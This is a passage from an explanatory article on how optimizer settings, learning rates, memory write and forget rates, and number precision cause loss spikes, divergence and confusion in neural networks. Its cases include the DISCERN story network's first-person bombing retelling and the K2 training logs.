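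This explanation is plausible, but Sakip and colleagues took it from Bai and colleagues and did not test it separately. A larger batch also averages out more noise, which makes squared gradients smaller. By itself, that would leave the old v too large and the steps too small. The abrupt rise in the learning rate is the more likely trigger. If a run is already close to its threshold, a 41% increase pushes it past, and √v then has to grow by about as much to bring the run back below the threshold.

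### Other explanations of loss spikes

Some researchers blame the loss surface instead of the optimizer. According to the "lower loss is sharper" hypothesis, which Bai and colleagues attribute to Li, Xu and Zhang, regions with a lower loss also have higher curvature, so a model that keeps improving eventually reaches a region too sharply curved for its learning rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because Adam still spikes on the bowl, where the curvature never changes. The surface may still matter in large networks, where curvature often rises during training. Bai and colleagues expect both causes to operate in large models and say that separating them remains an open problem.

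Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, also attribute spikes to Adam, but for a different reason. Of the four language models they trained at Meta, the one with 546 billion weights had prominent spikes, the one with 65 billion had milder ones, and those with 7 and 30 billion had none. All four used a beta2 of 0.95, which gives Adam a short memory, so a short memory does not always prevent spikes. Oversized steps for single weights cannot explain these spikes either, because a beta2 of 0.95 limits each weight's change to about 1.2 times the learning rate per step.

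Their theory starts with the early layers, where gradients sometimes shrank below epsilon. Epsilon then makes up most of the divisor, and the layer almost stops changing. A steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰, with epsilon at 10⁻⁸, moves a weight by only 1% of the learning rate. Because the layer is nearly frozen and large batches contain little noise, its gradients become almost the same from one step to the next. Meanwhile the other layers keep changing, until some batch produces a much larger gradient in that layer. If the gradient rises to 10⁻⁷ and stays there, the weight moves by 91% of the learning rate. The whole layer suddenly moves at nearly full speed, which produces larger gradients at the next step and sets off a chain reaction.

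In measurements around two spikes in the largest model, gradients in the early layers surged one step before the loss did, which fits this account. The theory also explains a puzzling result from the training of PaLM, another very large language model. Engineers got past a spike by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some data, yet the skipped data caused no spike when they used it later. The data were harmful only in combination with a particular state of the model and optimizer.

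The theory is less convincing about why the chain reaction is so destructive. Molybog and colleagues argue that when gradients hardly change between steps, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient, and that in a large model such a step has little to do with the best direction for reducing the loss. To show that this leads to divergence, they roughly approximate the model's curvature with random numbers. Peng and colleagues consider the same sign-like behaviour the main reason that Adam works well, and they cite experiments in which optimizers that use only signs matched or nearly matched Adam. So such steps can't always be disastrous. They may be dangerous mainly when a layer whose weights have barely changed for a long time suddenly begins to take them.

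The two theories also suggest opposite changes to epsilon. Molybog and colleagues propose lowering it, even to zero, so that no layer stops learning. Bai and colleagues found that raising it to 0.1 at the start of a spike removed the spike, because a large epsilon limits the effective learning rate. Starting training with so large a value can slow it, however. Both theories could be right, since the values they discuss differ by a factor of at least 10 million. A tiny epsilon lets the effective rate climb very high, a large one prevents that, and one close to the size of a layer's gradients may make the layer repeatedly stop and resume learning. Testing this would require training the same large model with different values of epsilon and beta2.

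### Choosing beta2

A lower beta2 lets v follow the gradients more closely, but it also makes v depend on fewer of them. The table applies the calculations above to four values of beta2, with step sizes in multiples of the learning rate.

| beta2 | Memory horizon (steps) | Step after a 100-fold jump, without momentum | Largest possible step, with beta1 at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 30 | 7.3 |
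| 0.95 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The last column is lowest when the two betas are equal, and Peng and colleagues built their own optimizer around that setting. When beta2 is below 0.81, the square of beta1, the size of the update has no upper limit. A large gradient then fades from the average in the denominator faster than it fades from m, so a few very small gradients can leave a large m divided by a number close to zero.

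Adam also handles noise less well when its memory is too short. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.1, but noise makes the batches alternate between 1.1 and −0.9. With a long memory and no momentum, √v settles at about 1, so the weight moves about 1.1 learning rates one way and 0.9 back, a net gain of about 0.2 every two steps. With no memory, √v equals the size of the newest gradient, so every step is exactly one learning rate and the alternating steps cancel out. Even without noise, such steps never shrink as the weight nears its best value, so it ends up hopping from side to side. In a two-weight test by Peng and colleagues, an optimizer of this kind kept oscillating and never reached the minimum. Bai and colleagues likewise saw denser oscillations replace spikes as they lowered beta2.

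Large language-model runs usually use a beta1 of 0.9 and a beta2 of 0.95. Sakip and colleagues used these values in 2026 and called them standard practice, and Bai and colleagues cite the reports on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 among recent work with a beta2 of 0.95 or lower. Bai and colleagues did not test 0.95 in their 187-million-weight runs, so the evidence that it reduces spikes comes from values above and below it.

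A larger batch is another reason to use a lower beta2. The correction from the first section lowers beta2 from 0.999 to 0.95 when the batch grows about 51-fold. But Adam's default is still 0.999, so an engineer who starts a large run without setting beta2 gets a memory 50 times as long as the one in those recipes.

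## Can wrong memory settings make a system confuse what it has been told?

Wrong settings can make a system attribute one person's actions to another, drift from one story into another, or lose the start of a long text. The best-known case is a small story-telling network that retold a bombing in the first person after researchers raised its learning rate. Some newer language models can make related errors because they keep what they read in a fixed-size memory.

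### How DISCERN stores and retells a story

Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed DISCERN, a group of small neural networks that reads simple stories and retells them in its own words. In *A Subsymbolic Model of Complex Story Understanding* (2005), Fidelman, Miikkulainen and Hoffman extended DISCERN to longer stories, which it builds from scripts. A script is a stock sequence of events with open slots. The script for a flight, for example, has slots for the traveller, the destination and the length of the flight.

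Two of the stories begin with the same flight to Chicago. In one, Bob, a member of a terrorist cell, plants a bomb at an airport. In the other, John takes the flight and then meets his girlfriend, Mary. Seven sentences in a row are identical apart from the name, so a small error could easily lead the network to the wrong ending.

The sentence parser reads each sentence word by word and records who did what to whom. The story parser combines the sentences into a completed script and labels the story positive, neutral or negative. The memory encoder then compresses the scripts from last to first, so each entry in the episodic memory holds one script, the story's emotion and a summary of the story from that point on.

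To retell a story, the story generator takes one entry and produces its sentences and a cue for the next entry. The cue consists of an emotion and a summary, and the memory returns the entry numerically closest to it. An inaccurate cue can therefore bring back part of another story. Names are also easy to swap because DISCERN can create words of the same kind by copying the numbers that represent their meaning and adding a different identity code to each copy.

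With normal settings, neither feature caused trouble. Fidelman and colleagues found no confusion between stories that shared long openings. Norman (2009), in *Neural Network Systems*, reported that a later version had almost 100 percent recall before the researchers began to damage it.

### Eight faults and 57 people

The damage was part of a study of schizophrenia. Some people with the illness drift from one story into another as they speak, which psychiatrists call derailment. Some have delusions that place them at the centre of events they had no part in. In *Using computational patients to evaluate illness mechanisms in schizophrenia* (2011), Hoffman, Grasemann and colleagues used DISCERN to compare possible causes of both symptoms.

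The researchers taught the network 28 stories. According to Discover's *Does. Not. Compute*, half were in the first person, with lines such as "I was a doctor", and half were third-person crime stories about characters such as the gangster Tony. Hoffman and colleagues report that each story had between three and seven scripts, and that the stories together used a vocabulary of 159 words. The network needed thousands of repetitions to learn the stories.

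The team then simulated eight faults, each based on a theory of the illness. In *Evaluating computational models of language disturbance in schizophrenia*, Grasemann, Hoffman and colleagues mention lost connections, a distorted working memory and an overactive store of word meanings, among others. The fault they called hyperlearning represented an excess of dopamine, a brain chemical that may mark experiences as important. They simulated it with "artificially high network learning rates".

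The networks with hyperlearning trained normally until the very end, when the team raised the learning rate and disrupted what the networks had learned, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Researchers at U. of Texas and Yale Use Computers to Simulate Schizophrenia*. The researchers had expected a loss of connections to be the best explanation. IEEE Spectrum's *Schizophrenic Computer Points to New Theory of Disease* (2011) reports that they tried hyperlearning only after seven other faults had failed to produce the kind of language they were looking for.

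Thirty-seven patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 20 healthy people learned three stories and tried to recall them a week later. The two groups were similar in age, gender and parents' education. Hoffman and colleagues compared the errors in these retellings with those of each damaged network. All eight faults matched the healthy group's errors equally well. Hyperlearning matched the patients' errors better than the other faults did, and the difference was statistically significant.

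If all eight faults can reproduce the healthy group's ordinary lapses of memory, someone diagnosing a network can't tell from a few such lapses whether its learning rate was wrong. Only the patients' pattern of errors pointed to one fault above the rest.

### The first-person bombing

In one of the crime stories, a terrorist named Tony drives to city hall and detonates a bomb. After researchers changed the learning rate, DISCERN retold the story in the first person. It also replaced a crime boss named Vito with "I". UT Austin's *Scientists Afflict Computers with Schizophrenia to Better Understand the Human Brain* (2011) reported that DISCERN had "claimed responsibility" for a terrorist bombing, and Yale Alumni Magazine's *Virtual insanity* called the claim a false confession.

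DISCERN had learned about the bombing from one of its stories, and its error was to put "I" where "Tony" belonged. "I" was one of the 159 words DISCERN knew, and it filled the main character's slot in half of the stories. Nothing connected the word to DISCERN itself. The network made other swaps too. In an example from Discover, a story about Tony the mob boss became one about Mary the mob boss. But Hoffman and colleagues describe the confusion between first-person characters and crime characters as systematic, so the bombing claim was more than an isolated error.

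The type of error depended on where Grasemann intensified the training. Changes to the story generator led to swapped characters, and changes to the memory encoder led to derailment, in which the network jumped between stories. This may be because, in the 2005 version, the story generator produces the sentences, including names, while the memory encoder produces the summaries that DISCERN uses to find the next script. If two stories' summaries become too similar, the closest match to a cue may belong to the wrong story.

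A single number can illustrate why a high learning rate encourages such swaps. Suppose two stories have the same opening, and p measures how strongly that opening suggests "I" rather than "Tony". The first-person story moves p towards 1 and Tony's story moves it towards 0, each time by the learning rate multiplied by the remaining distance.

If the stories alternate and the learning rate is 0.01, p stays between 0.497 and 0.503, so the opening favours neither character and the other details of the story can determine which one it is. At a learning rate of 0.9, p is 0.91 after the first-person story and 0.09 after Tony's. The opening then strongly favours whichever character came last, and this can outweigh the details that should determine the character. DISCERN has many more weights than this, but its stories share them in a similar way.

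### What "stop forgetting" meant

A higher learning rate makes a network forget its earlier training faster. Suppose a stored number moves towards each new example by a fraction equal to the learning rate. After ten examples, its original value still counts for 90% at a rate of 0.01, but only 3% at a rate of 0.3. The UT Austin release is therefore misleading, taken literally, when it says that raising the learning rate amounted to "essentially telling it to stop forgetting so much". Norman's article had used similar wording two years earlier.

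The phrase makes more sense if "forgetting" means ignoring. Grasemann says in the same release that "it's an important mechanism to be able to ignore things". At a low learning rate, the accidental details of any one example barely affect the weights, and only patterns that recur in many examples have a large effect. At a high rate, the newest example changes the weights a lot, even if its details are irrelevant. The Chronicle likewise describes hyperlearning as paying too much attention to recent information and not integrating it enough with what came before.

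Other accounts describe the change to DISCERN's learning rate in psychiatric terms. Yale Alumni Magazine writes that the team altered the rate at which the network consolidated memories, meaning how quickly it moved experience into long-term storage. Grasemann's dissertation, *A computational model of language pathology in schizophrenia*, calls hyperlearning "overly intense memory consolidation".

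### How far the result reaches

In the study, a network retold its stories almost perfectly and then, after a short period of training at a higher learning rate, attributed crimes to the wrong character in intelligible sentences. Longer training may have contributed, since IEEE Spectrum reports that Grasemann both extended the training and gave it more weight. But he told UT Austin that the abnormal language appeared "if you crank up the learning rate in DISCERN high enough", so the rate itself mattered.

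The study has limits as evidence about accidents. The team raised the learning rate deliberately and was looking for errors of this kind. Hoffman told IEEE Spectrum that a model with enough parameters can be made to do "just about anything", although he found the result more convincing because nobody had planned it. DISCERN was also tiny, and its training ended unusually. Language-model training normally lowers the learning rate towards the end and averages the gradients of many examples at each step, so the last text has much less influence than DISCERN's last story did.

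There is also no evidence that DISCERN believed it had bombed anything. Its task was to retell stories, and it had no other knowledge to compare them with and no way to act on them. As a model of illness, it covers only some speech symptoms. Grasemann and Hoffman both acknowledged that only laboratory or clinical work could prove the hyperlearning hypothesis.

### Write strength

The higher learning rate changed DISCERN's weights, so its errors would have lasted until someone retrained it. In Gated DeltaNet, which the first section introduced, the write strength acts as the learning rate of a temporary table of keys and values. Leaving forgetting aside, the network stores a value v under a key k by the delta rule:

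new S = S − b × (Sk − v)kᵀ

Here S is the table, b is the write strength and Sk is the value that the table currently returns for the key. Sk − v is therefore the error before the write. Looking up the same key afterwards gives

new error = (1 − b × |k|²) × old error

where |k| is the length of the key, treated as an arrow in space. If the key has a length of 1, each write multiplies the error by 1 − b.

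With a write strength of 1, the new value replaces the old one exactly. With 0.1, 90% of the error remains after one write and 48% after seven, so a fact that a text mentions only once is barely stored. With 2.5, each write multiplies the error by −1.5, so an error of 1 grows in size to 1.5 and then 2.25. The stability threshold for the write strength is 2, the same as for the learning rate in gradient descent on a bowl with a curvature of 1.

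The length of the key also matters, because doubling it has the same effect as quadrupling the write strength. A write strength of 0.9, which looks safe, then acts like 3.6, and each write makes the error 2.6 times as large. Gated DeltaNet avoids this by scaling its keys to a length of 1 and keeping the write strength between 0 and 1. Within those limits, writing to the same key again can't increase the error for that key, whatever the text.

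That guarantee depends on the memory being a simple table. Titans, a Google design, uses a small neural network as its memory and updates its weights by gradient descent as the model processes text. It computes a step size, a momentum setting and a forgetting rate from that text. When the memory has several layers, the curvature can change as the memory fills, so a fixed cap on the step size no longer ensures stability.

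Even a stable write can mix up two facts if their keys overlap. Suppose a text says that Anna is in room 10 and then that Ben is in room 20. Their keys each have a length of 1 and overlap by 0.6, where 0 would mean perpendicular and 1 identical. With a write strength of 1, the table first stores Anna's room correctly, but the overlap makes it return 6 for Ben. Storing Ben's room then requires a correction of 14, and 60% of that is also added to the value returned for Anna. The table now returns 20 for Ben and 18.4 for Anna, which is much closer to Ben's room number than to her own.

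This is the nearest equivalent to DISCERN's swapped characters. A lower write strength would reduce the leak, but the table would store Ben's room inaccurately. Separate keys solve the problem only up to a limit. If each key consists of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another, and any further key must overlap with at least one of them.

### Forget factors

The forget gate frees up space in the table by shrinking old entries. If it multiplies them by the same factor at every token, the share of an entry that remains is that factor raised to the number of tokens since the entry was written. A factor of 0.99 leaves 0.004% after 1,000 tokens, while 0.999 leaves 37%. A change of less than 1% in the factor therefore determines whether the model can still use something from a few pages earlier.

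A factor very close to 1 causes the opposite problem, because old entries pile up and interfere with new ones. Suppose a simpler memory adds each value to the table without first correcting what is already there. Each value has a size of 1 and a random sign, and each key consists of 100 random numbers scaled to a length of 1. Two such keys typically overlap by about 0.1, so every surviving entry disturbs a lookup slightly. With a forget factor of f, the typical total disturbance on a very long text is 0.1/√(1 − f²).

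| Forget factor | Left after 1,000 tokens | Left after 10,000 tokens | Typical disturbance on a very long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | almost nothing | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.005% | 2.2 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 37% | 7.1 |

The newest entry has a size of 1, so at a factor of 0.9999 the interference is about seven times as large as the value the model is reading. The delta rule reduces this interference by correcting the old value before writing, but can't prevent it once there are more keys than available directions.

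The best factor depends on how long the text is and how much of it matters later. Gated DeltaNet adjusts the factor to the text, but it learns how from training texts of limited length.

### When the input is longer than the training texts

Most evidence on this problem comes from Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, which are language-model designs with a fixed-size memory. Researchers call the contents of this memory the state. A standard transformer uses attention, which keeps a separate record of every earlier token. It doesn't need to overwrite anything, but its memory grows with the text.

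In Mamba, the share of the first token's information that survives to the end of the input is

exp(A × sum of all later Δ)

where A is a decay rate and Δ is a step size that the network computes for each token. A is always negative and Δ is never negative, so old information can't grow. But the sum increases with the length of the input. If A is −1 and Δ averages 0.002, about 14% of the first token's information survives for 1,000 tokens. After 16,000 tokens, the share is about one part in 80 trillion.

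*DeciMamba* (2024) found this kind of loss in trained models. Their decay settings made memory fade slowly enough for the training length but too fast for longer inputs, so information from the beginning no longer reached the end. The damage occurred in layers that need to carry information across the whole text. Slowing decay everywhere would be a poor fix, because other layers process only nearby words and need fast decay.

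*Stuffed Mamba: Oversized States Lead to the Inability to Forget* (2024) attributes Mamba-2's failures beyond its training length to too little forgetting. A memory that is larger than the training texts require never fills up during training, so the model can do well without learning to erase anything. When it later reads a much longer text, old information crowds out the new, causing a breakdown that some researchers call "state collapse". Training on longer sequences enabled the models to handle longer inputs, which supports this explanation because longer texts force a model to learn what to discard.

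The two explanations could both be correct. They concern different versions of Mamba, and a model could forget too quickly in some layers and too slowly in others. In both explanations, the model learned settings that worked for short texts and then applied them to long ones.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) builds on the idea that models fail to learn to forget and proposes a more general cause, the "unexplored states hypothesis". Training often begins each text with an empty memory, so it covers only the memory states that short texts can produce. A long input leads to states that did not occur in training, and the model handles them badly.

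This explanation suggests remedies that take less computation than training on very long texts. Engineers can start a training text with the state left over from another text, or divide a long text into pieces and carry the state from one piece to the next without calculating gradients through the whole text. According to the paper, training needs to cover states similar to those at the end of long inputs, but this does not always require long training sequences. The paper's remedies leave the architecture unchanged.

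A fixed-size memory can still handle long inputs better than attention does. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compared how well an attention model, a Mamba model and a hybrid of the two could find a passkey hidden in a text after training on sequences of 1,024 tokens. All three were nearly perfect within the training length. At about 2,000 tokens, the attention model found 12% of the passkeys, the hybrid 53% and Mamba 76%. At about 16,000 tokens, the attention model found none and Mamba found 22%.

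The paper attributes the collapse of attention to its position markers, which took values that the model had never seen in training. Mamba's state contains no such markers, but it still failed to find more than three quarters of the passkeys at 16 times its training length. The score doesn't show whether the missing passkeys had faded from memory or become mixed up with other text. A test with many similar facts, such as the room numbers of a hundred people, would reveal more about confusion.

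On more realistic tasks, Mamba's scores stayed between 10.2 and 11.2 at lengths from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Each task had only 20 examples, so small differences are not very informative, but there was no sign of a sudden collapse.

### What limits on the settings can and cannot do

Designers can build limits on decay, write strength and key length into a model before training, and these can stop errors from growing indefinitely. But they don't ensure that the model remembers the right things for the right length of time. Forget factors of 0.99 and 0.9999 are both within the permitted range, yet either could be badly wrong for a particular text.

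Some methods therefore adjust the settings of a finished model. *Stuffed Mamba* describes work that extends the length of text Mamba can handle by controlling Δ, including changes that make the state retain more. This should help if information is fading too quickly, the problem *DeciMamba* found. If the memory is already overcrowded, retaining more would probably make it worse, so an engineer needs to know which problem a model has before changing the setting. *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (2025) instead describes a method for keeping the memory from overfilling.

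No setting can give a fixed-size memory unlimited capacity. *Stuffed Mamba* cites earlier research in which Mamba had trouble copying text from its input unless its state grew in proportion to the text. Adding attention avoids this limit in principle, but the hybrid in *Fixed State, Long Reach* did worse than Mamba alone when the input was longer than those used in training.

Such a failure can occur without anyone changing a setting. A user can cause it by pasting in a document much longer than the training texts, and the model may still write fluently while it mixes up who did what. The damage is temporary, because the model starts its next conversation with an empty memory.

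## What do these failures look like when large models are trained?

Most of these failures appear as sudden peaks in the loss curve. A peak a few steps wide usually does no lasting harm, but one that lasts a hundred steps or more can damage the model, so engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and try again. Another kind of failure comes late in a long run that had looked healthy, and can waste most of the computing budget. High learning rates make all of these failures more likely. In the best-documented cases, though, the learning rate did harm only in combination with something else, such as the network's design or the precision of its arithmetic.

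### Narrow spikes, wide spikes and divergence

The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes the training logs of its K2 models, which are unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion weights, and its loss was about 0.9 for much of the first phase of training. A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%.

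In one narrow spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, so the typical probability fell from 41% to 34%. Training then continued as before. A much wider spike began at step 84,114. The loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, which corresponds to a probability of less than half a percent, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. More than 400 steps after the spike began, the loss was still higher than normal. The run then restarted from step 82,001, and this time the loss did not rise over the same steps.

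Because the run went back to an earlier point, nobody can tell whether the loss would have recovered by itself. Records of large runs probably show few complete divergences for the same reason. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) let small models diverge. One with 404 million weights ended with a loss of 28.2. Assigning equal probability to each of its roughly 50,000 tokens would have given a loss of 10.8. The model did worse than that because it gave very high probabilities to the wrong tokens.

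*LLM360 K2* (2025), on an earlier K2 model with 65 billion weights, suggests why long spikes do more harm than short ones. Gradients are usually very large during a spike, and gradient clipping scales them down, so a short spike barely changes the weights. If a spike lasts more than 100 steps, some of its gradients are small enough that they aren't clipped. The team found these long spikes destructive, called them malignant and went back to earlier checkpoints to get past them. The run had two major ones. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on observation of one run.

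Other teams have also found that wide spikes do more damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, reports that narrow spikes had minimal effect, while wide ones sometimes pushed benchmark results close to random guessing. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained language models on biological sequences and structures, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data. Comparing held-out loss is a better check than watching the training loss recover, but these spikes were all brief, and a similar loss doesn't prove that every ability survived.

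### What a model predicts during a spike

Chen and colleagues examined single predictions during a spike in a model with 162 million weights. In the worst one, the text so far ended in "that War.The Command", and the next token should have been "ery", completing "Commandery". The model instead gave the token "ible" a logit of 782. A logit is the raw score a model gives an option before converting the scores to probabilities, and 782 is extremely high. The loss on this one token was 610.

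A few predictions like this can produce a spike. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100, they add 0.2 to the average loss, which is about the height of the narrow spike in the 375-billion-weight model.

The error also depended heavily on the exact wording. When the researchers changed only "Command" to a comma, the loss fell to 12.7 and the top predictions became ordinary words, such as "the" and "however". Text generated during a brief spike would therefore probably look mostly normal, with an occasional absurd word, while a fully diverged model would produce nonsense throughout.

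### Is the training data at fault?

Engineers have returned to earlier checkpoints after spikes since at least 2022, when Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT-175B came out. According to Chen and colleagues, teams training large models at that time also skipped the data near a spike or adjusted the learning rate. Skipping data makes sense if the data caused the spike, but the PaLM batches discussed earlier didn't cause spikes when training started from other checkpoints.

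The 375-billion-weight run in *K2-Horizon* shows the same thing in more detail. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Engineers restarted the run from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. This happened in five of the six attempts that got as far as step 199,538. The run passed this point only after engineers went back to step 196,000, and it did so again in four later restarts.

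The repeated failures at one place suggest that the replays used the same data in the same order. If so, the data alone did not cause the failures here either. But going back to an earlier checkpoint did not fix the underlying problem. The loss soon spiked again, and near step 200,520 the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a deeper rollback allowed it to continue.

The smaller models in the same family, with 7 and 32 billion weights, were trained on identical batches at every step. The data alone therefore can't explain why the 7-billion model had 403 spikes on the path to its final version while the 32-billion model had 100.

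Chen and colleagues tested data skipping on what they call fast spikes, which rise suddenly and usually recover. They skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent average, and restored the optimizer to its state from one or two steps earlier. The spikes came back a few steps later. Ignoring only the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

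Changing the network's normalization layers worked much better. These layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, and in the models that spiked, they had no adjustable weights. When the researchers gave them a learnable scale, the fast spikes disappeared in all five pairs of matched runs, with no change to the learning rate. So a particular batch can set off a fast spike, but only in a model that is already vulnerable.

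### The learning rate in recent runs

Spikes are still common. Chen and colleagues cite recent reports of them from DeepSeek and Kimi, among others. The latest training recipe from Marin, an open-source project, includes z-loss, which penalizes very large logits. Marin's results became substantially worse without it.

The number of spikes is a poor guide to the harm they do. The OLMo project, which also builds open models, measures the share of steps whose loss is more than seven standard deviations from its recent level. By this measure, the 404-million-weight models that Chen and colleagues trained at a very high learning rate spiked on fewer than one step in 900, with or without z-loss. But they finished with an average loss of 3.92 without z-loss and 3.21 with it.

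The timing of the spikes is better evidence about the learning rate. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with about 70 billion weights that was trained with a gradually falling learning rate. The vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* also had a falling learning rate, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40%. The larger models stayed at their highest learning rate until the end of pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Between 43% and 67% of their spikes came in the first 40%, which is much closer to the 40% that an even spread would give.

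The institute suspects that the constant high rate allowed spikes to continue late into training. This fits the stability threshold, because training stays stable at higher curvature when the learning rate is lower. But the comparison wasn't controlled, since the smallest model also differed in size, vocabulary and amount of data. A constant rate also doesn't always produce spikes. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large model that trained without a single spike, even during a stage that kept the learning rate constant. The paper attributes this to the arrangement of the normalization layers and how the team chose the starting weights.

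After pre-training, the 375-billion-weight model was trained further, mostly at lower learning rates. In the stages that led to the final model, spikes fell from about 34 to about 21 per 100,000 steps. That is a modest drop, but 10 of the 12 later spikes barely met the definition of a spike. The data and the length of the texts also changed, so the lower learning rate may not be the only cause.

The learning rate also affects how long a model's weights retain old updates. Most large runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the fraction removed is the learning rate multiplied by a decay setting, so each past update fades just as a past gradient fades from Adam's averages. The memory horizon is

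1 / (learning rate × weight decay)

The 65-billion-weight K2 model had a peak learning rate of 0.00015 and a weight decay of 0.1, which gives a horizon of about 67,000 steps. Doubling only the learning rate would halve this horizon, so past updates would influence the weights for less time. In small-scale tests for *K2-V2*, a badly chosen horizon made spikes more frequent, and the team tuned it before the main run.

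In the same run, the overall size of the weights stopped changing when the learning rate fell below 0.0000015. The team suspected that the updates had become too small for the computer's number format to register and that the model might have stopped learning, so they ended pre-training at a somewhat higher learning rate.

A smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee that a model is working well. *K2-Horizon* describes a sudden drop in test scores during the second stage of training a model with 3.7 billion weights. At one checkpoint, scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but the loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint, and ended up higher than before the drop. If training had ended at the weak checkpoint, someone watching only the loss would have released a much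 weaker model.

### Time-bomb spikes

The failure that gives the least warning on the loss curve is what Chen and colleagues call a time-bomb spike. Despite the name, the loss rises slowly late in training and doesn't come back down.

To study it, they trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens each, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. That is about 240 tokens per weight, 12 times what the widely used Chinchilla rule recommends for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. Developers often exceed this amount because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. All the models had normalization layers with a learnable scale, which had removed the fast spikes.

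For most of training, the loss curves looked similar. Then several of the runs at higher learning rates stopped improving, and their loss rose until the end. The learning rate was already falling by then, so overly large recent steps can't be the only cause, and a problem had been building up earlier.

Short test runs can miss this problem. The researchers trained models with 28 million weights at a learning rate of 0.1 for 4, 8, 12 or 16 billion tokens. The shorter runs ended before the serious trouble began, while the longer ones got steadily worse near the end. An engineer who tested this learning rate for only 4 billion tokens would have had no reason to think it unsafe.

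### How drifting logits break a model

The problem builds up in the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of token i is

gradient = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The probabilities and the y values each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero.

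Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. To keep the example simple, the logits themselves are the weights. Their gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent raises the first logit by 0.3 times the learning rate and lowers the others by 0.2 and 0.1 times the learning rate, so their average doesn't change.

Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, which is smaller for rare tokens. If the usual sizes for three tokens are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, then without momentum the first logit rises by the learning rate and the other two each fall by twice the learning rate. The average logit therefore falls by the learning rate. A higher learning rate makes each shift larger, and longer training adds up more of them.

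In exact arithmetic, this drift would be harmless, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. But most large models are trained with BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about eight significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048.

Chen and colleagues give the example of two logits, 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of about 27% and 73%. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 stores both as −1,024, so both probabilities become 50%.

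To test whether rounding causes the failures, the researchers trained 28-million-weight models on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the output layer. "Mixed" means the layer calculates in BF16 but stores its weights in 32 bits, as is usual in large runs. The table shows how many runs out of five developed a time-bomb spike. A dash means no result.

| Precision of the output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
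|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 only | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but those runs stayed stable throughout. In the BF16 runs, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The failures also disappeared when the researchers kept the BF16 arithmetic but limited logit growth, using any of three methods, including z-loss. Since either higher precision or limited logit growth prevented the failures, there is strong evidence that rounding error and logit growth cause them together.

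Raising beta1 from 0.9 to 0.99 in the output layer, which gives the optimizer a longer memory of past gradients, improved the final loss, but the 404-million-weight model still failed at the highest learning rate. The usual beta2 of 0.95 doesn't protect against time-bomb spikes either, since all these runs used it.

The experiments used unusually high learning rates and small batches, which made failure more likely than in a normal run. They also left out weight decay, which delays this kind of failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to larger models under ordinary conditions. The mechanism doesn't require an extreme learning rate, since a lower rate still causes drift, only more slowly. But nobody has yet shown that this mechanism has ruined a large commercial run.

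### Cause, trigger or condition?

By the test proposed in the first section, the learning process is at fault if changing only the learning rate makes a failure go away. Time-bomb spikes meet this test, but changing only the precision of the output layer also makes them go away, so an engineer could just as well blame the number format. In these experiments, the high learning rate was one of several necessary conditions, and an unlucky batch triggered the fast spikes.

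A high learning rate isn't harmful in itself. In a separate set of runs, Chen and colleagues trained a 404-million-weight model with AdamW at different learning rates. At 0.145 it finished with a loss of 3.25, and at 0.175 it diverged and finished at 11.1. They then replaced AdamW in the output layer with gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't make the average logit drift, and gave that layer its own learning rate. With the rest of the network training at 0.3, the model reached a loss of 3.17, lower than AdamW alone achieved at any rate in that comparison.

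The learning rate at which AdamW failed also depended partly on chance. Five AdamW runs at a rate of 0.15, identical except for their random seeds, finished with noticeably different losses. An engineer training near the limit could therefore see one run succeed and the next fail with the same settings.

### Chemistry models

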